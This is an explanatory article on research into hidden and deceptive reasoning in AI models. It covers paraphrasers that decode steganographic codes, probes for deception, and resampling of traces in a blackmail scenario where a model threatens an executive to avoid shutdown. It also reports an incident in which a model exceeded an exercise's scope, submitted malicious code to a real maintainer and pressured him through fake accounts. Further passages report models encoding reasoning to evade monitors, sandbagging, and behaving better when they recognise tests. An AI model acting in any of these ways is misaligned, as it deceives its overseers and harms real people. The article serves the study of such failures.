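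A gap of zero doesn't mean that everything in a text is stated openly, either. In another loan experiment, a model learned to write about English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh applicants in a positive one. The tone of the summary revealed the decision, and both the trained model and an untrained one predicted about 88 per cent of the loan decisions correctly with it, so there was no positive gap. Yet neither could identify the applicants' nationality, the reason for the decisions, from the summary.

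A model acting as the informed reader in the comparison could also deliberately answer badly to hide how much its reasoning helps it. A paraphrase test is less vulnerable to this because it measures the accuracy of newly trained students rather than the original model.

### A paraphraser that decodes

A developer can also use the gap to train a better paraphraser. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small model for shrinking the gap. They also penalised it when its paraphrase changed the answer of the reader who knows the code, because an ordinary paraphrase can close the gap by making the text less useful to that reader. In the coin-flip experiment, this training nearly eliminated the gap. The new text helped the uninformed reader much more than the original had, and the informed reader lost almost nothing. A similar paraphraser trained without the reward for shrinking the gap left most of the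 code in place.

This would be more useful to a monitor than erasing the code, because it reveals the hidden reasoning. It also avoids the choice between a mild paraphraser that leaves codes in place and an aggressive one that damages facts. But the training requires a reader who knows the code, and the experiment used a handful of codewords in a very simple task.

The loan results have similar limits. Anwar and colleagues planted each code through explicit examples. A code that a model develops during reinforcement learning may be less consistent and easier for a paraphraser to disrupt. Real encoded reasoning could also combine several channels, while each of their codes used only one. Their summaries were synthetic, and loan applications leave a writer many choices about what to mention and how to describe it. Mathematical reasoning probably offers fewer choices, so Anthropic's tests are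 somewhat more reassuring than the loan results alone would suggest.

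## Does deception survive rewriting and resampling?

A false claim survives a faithful paraphrase, but the style that often accompanies falsehood does not, and some detectors rely heavily on that style. Researchers can measure how often a model deceives only by running it many times. Resampling also suggests that a model's stated reasons sometimes don't drive its behaviour. In a simulated replay of a real incident, a model kept attacking a software maintainer even after researchers had contradicted its excuse that the maintainer wasn't real.

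### A falsehood, a style and a tendency

Paraphrasing the bridge summary preserves its false claim about the second bolt, just as rewriting preserved most false claims in training text. But a false claim is a lie only if the speaker has information to the contrary. The sentence about the second bolt is a mistake if the model misread the log, and deceptive if the model read the log correctly but overstated the repair because training had rewarded good news. The sentence and its possible paraphrases are the same in both cases.

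| Property | After a faithful paraphrase | After resampling |
|---|---|---|
| The false claim | Stays | Returns as often as the model tends to make it |
| The style | Changes | Returns if it is the model's usual style |
| The tendency to deceive | Not tested | Can be estimated as a rate |

### What fake-news detectors had learned

Many fake-news detectors judge an article by its text alone. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) tested whether 13 of them responded to the claims or to the style. They used three collections, each half real and half fake: 450 political articles from PolitiFact, about 7,900 celebrity gossip articles from GossipCop, and 7,500 articles from the LUN dataset. GPT-3.5 rewrote the fake test articles in the style of CNN and the real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid.

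The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the real and fake classes, before and after the rewriting. Random guessing would score about 50.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, a small network trained on the articles | 80 → 71 | 71 → 68 | 79 → 66 |
| RoBERTa, a language model given further training on the articles | 87 → 76 | 74 → 71 | 82 → 52 |
| LLaMA2-13B, a chat model without such training | 63 → 33 | 54 → 26 | 71 → 33 |

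A fall towards 50 is ambiguous, because the rewriting could have damaged the content or made every article unfamiliar. Rewriting the real articles in CNN's style and the fake ones in the tabloid's would have been a control. But LLaMA2's score of 26 is too low to come from guessing. When half the articles are fake, a detector that is right at least half the time scores at least 33, so LLaMA2 was wrong more often than right. It evidently treated a tabloid style as a sign of falsehood and a sober style as a sign of truth.

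In another version of the test, GPT-3.5 imitated *The Sun* instead of the *National Enquirer*, and RoBERTa's score on LUN was 68 rather than 52. Imitating the *New York Times* instead of CNN changed the score by only about one point. The two tabloid versions differed only in the real articles, so about half of RoBERTa's 30-point loss depended on how lurid those articles sounded. Such a detector would flag accurate reporting in a popular style as well as miss falsehoods in a sober one.

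The losses were largest on LUN, whose fake articles are satire, hoaxes and propaganda, each with a distinctive style. Wu and colleagues think this led the detectors to rely even more on style. Detectors of machine-written text can also depend on wording, but wording is at least part of what they are meant to recognise.

Rewriting can also help train a better detector. Wu and colleagues trained their detector, SheepDog, on each article along with one sober and one lurid rewrite, and penalised it for giving them different verdicts. It scored 86 on the restyled LUN articles and 93 on the originals, where RoBERTa had scored 82. Without the restyled versions in training, its score on the restyled articles fell to 53.

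SheepDog's protection depends on which styles it trains on. It scored about 86 on restyled LUN articles when all the lurid training versions were "sensational", but about 77 when they were all "emotionally triggering". It also can't check claims against outside facts, so it would have no basis for judging a sober sentence about a second new bolt.

### Do probes respond to deception?

A *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its text, might be able to tell a lie from an honest mistake even when both are worded the same way. Researchers typically train one on activations from honest and dishonest answers.

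Some training methods hold the wording fixed. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a probe trained on the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. Since the statements are identical, the probe can't use their wording or topic to tell the two cases apart. But it may learn to recognise the instruction to be dishonest, which wouldn't help with a model that deceives without being told to.

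*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who contradict the facts, and reports failures. Role-play is a useful test because it separates falsehood from deception. A model playing a flat-earther says false things without misleading anyone who knows it is acting. The paper also notes that some probes presented as deception detectors were in effect trained to detect lies. Such a probe could miss a model that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements.

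The performance of probes also depends heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of this prompt explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance, far more than the training data or the choice of layer. The best single probe improved the AUC by only 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is optimistic because it relies on choosing the probes after seeing the results. Still, the difference suggests that probes detect several properties that accompany different kinds of deception rather than one property common to all of them.

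*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trains a fresh probe on half of each test collection and tests it on the other half. If the fresh probe succeeds where a general one fails, the activations contain something that separates honest from deceptive answers in that collection, though it could be a difference in topic or wording. *Caught in the Act* (2025) looks for such shortcuts in probes for six models. One check repeatedly removes the direction in the activations that a probe uses and looks for another that works. Another measures which parts of the input most affect the probe's output.

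*Telling FIBS* (2026), the most favourable recent report, finds that probes effectively detect sabotage, as well as deception that a model doesn't put into words. It compares the probes with asking the model whether it answered truthfully and measuring how much more probable "no" is than "yes".

A direct test would vary the truth of a statement separately from its wording. Researchers could give a model two versions of the bridge log, one with two new bolts and one with a single new bolt, and collect summaries in which it wrote that the crew had replaced both. A deception probe should give a high score only when the log recorded a single new bolt and the model had understood it. The score should stay about the same when the researchers reword the log and the model phrases the summary differently. The model would have to write the new summaries itself, because its activations may differ when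 it reads someone else's paraphrase.

### One trace is one draw

A reasoning model samples each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different chains of thought and different decisions. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is too little evidence of what caused a decision. A trace might include the sentence "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" and end in blackmail, but the model might have resorted to blackmail without that sentence.

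Macar and colleagues tested this in a scenario adapted from Aengus Lynch and colleagues. The model plays Alex, an assistant that handles a company's email. Alex learns that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and will wipe Alex at five o'clock. They collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four open models, then measured the effect of each sentence.

1. They cut the trace just before the sentence.
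2. The model wrote 100 new continuations from that point.
3. They selected the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning, as judged by an embedding.
4. A language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The researchers then compared these outcomes with those that followed when the original sentence stayed in place.

They measured the difference with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If *p* is the probability of an outcome without the original sentence and *q* its probability with the sentence, the divergence is

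importance = Σ p log(p / q),

where the sum runs over the six outcomes. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

Removing a sentence once may not remove the idea, because the model can express it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling whenever similar content reappeared. A sentence's *resilience* is the number of times it takes to resample before the idea stops reappearing. Their stricter measure of importance uses only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

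Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, disappearing after about one to four interventions. Their importance on the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Assuming only two outcomes and a 50 per cent chance of blackmail with the sentence present, a divergence of that size would mean a change of 2 to 4 percentage points in that chance. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle a threat, had more effect. On the simpler measure, all the categories had looked about equally important.

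Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation statements were probably rationalisations, but they call this a null finding and don't consider it definitive. Removing the statements leaves the shutdown emails in the prompt, so the model could still plan to stop Kyle out of self-preservation without stating that motive. Removing the threat of shutdown from the emails would test this motive better. The measure of meaning is also crude, because it counts a new sentence as different if its similarity to the original is below the median, even if most of the new sentences are close to the original.

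Another experiment shows how reasoning can mislead without an obvious lie. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they chose a reasoning trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the beginning of the trace, and sampled 100 continuations.

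The model chose the hinted answer more often when given more of the trace. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30 per cent less often with the hint. A faithful paraphrase would preserve most of these choices, and a monitor looking for a false sentence might not find one.

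### Hand-edited reasoning

Editing a trace by hand takes less compute than resampling it. Macar and colleagues compared the two by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. For the edited version, they wrote sentences by hand or took them from another model or from a different trace by the same model. For the resampled version, they had the model write many possible next sentences and chose ones with the intended meaning.

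The handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on the final decisions. Resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. The difference was smaller in the text immediately around the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan there 65 per cent of the time and resampled ones 67 per cent, but handwritten sentences had no visible effect 25 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for resampled ones. The model's later text often didn't reflect the insertion or soon reversed it.

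Part of the advantage may come from what the resampled sentences say. A doubt written by the model may mention Kyle or the particular plan, while a handwritten one may be more general. Having another model paraphrase the resampled sentences would help separate the effect of their content from that of their familiar wording.

The result also affects how to interpret paraphrase tests of reasoning, such as the one by Lanham and colleagues. If a model tends to disregard text it wouldn't have written, such a test can underestimate how much the model's own wording matters.

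### What three deceptive runs in 100 can show

Suppose a model deceives its user in 3 of 100 runs from the same prompt. The best estimate of the rate is 3 per cent, but the sample is small. The usual shortcut for a 95 per cent interval, 3 per cent plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives −0.3 to 6.3 per cent, and a negative rate is impossible. The *Wilson interval* works better for rare events:

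(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.03, n = 100 and z = 1.96, this is (0.0492 ± 0.0386) / 1.0384, or roughly 1 to 8.5 per cent. In a million similar conversations, the model might deceive anywhere from about 10,000 to 85,000 users.

If researchers then edit the prompt and see no deception in 100 new runs, the interval is 0 to 3.7 per cent. This overlaps the first interval, so the edit may have had no effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 3 to 1.5 per cent, they would need about 1,500 runs of each version. The calculation also assumes independent runs of one prompt, so the interval doesn't cover the model's behaviour in other situations.

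### Replaying the AISI incident

AISI investigated a real case in July 2026. In a cybersecurity exercise, it had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network and given the model access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

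Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If this mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code.

They started from the summary that replaces a model's earlier record when a task becomes too long. They removed misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. They ran the replay 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

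Mythos 5 continued the attack, or preparations for one, in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, and the rate didn't fall as the researchers added clarifications. The experiment changed several facts at once, so it doesn't measure the effect of each. But the full set didn't stop the attack, so the mistaken belief can't have been necessary for it.

Mythos 5's answers to direct questions suggest that it had not simply overlooked the handwritten clarifications, the way models often did in *Thought Branches*. With about four clarifications, it began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It could therefore use the information when asked, even though it did not act on it.

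A direct order had far more effect. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section telling the model not to attack and to undo what it had done, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (Wilson interval 4 to 30 per cent). The order clearly helped but left a substantial risk.

The excuse also came back, so the false claim was resilient in the terms of *Thought Branches*. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, and it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. In 18 of the 25 runs, another model judged that the results the attacker had seen were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that they were evidence for a link in only one run.

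Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed out that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, although a human programmer who uses the assistant might have one too. All the invalid arguments they saw supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they could not confirm this without access to the training data.

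Such reasoning can mislead a monitor even if the model hides nothing. In a similar incident at Anthropic, a monitor that read the model's reasoning would probably not have raised an alarm, because the reasoning made the attack look legitimate. Paraphrasing wouldn't help, since a faithful paraphrase would repeat the same bad argument.

Some findings depended on how the researchers worded their question. When asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models said yes in situations where they often attacked anyway. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

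A replay shows what a model does in only one situation, so Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios, running each several times. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in one run out of 300 and Opus 5.5 in none out of 300, a difference too small to show which of the two is safer.

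The low rates may not carry over to real use. The newer Claude models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, while Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may have improved, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. Running the same scenarios more often would narrow the interval around each rate, but it couldn't tell these explanations apart, because the models could recognise the test in the new runs too.
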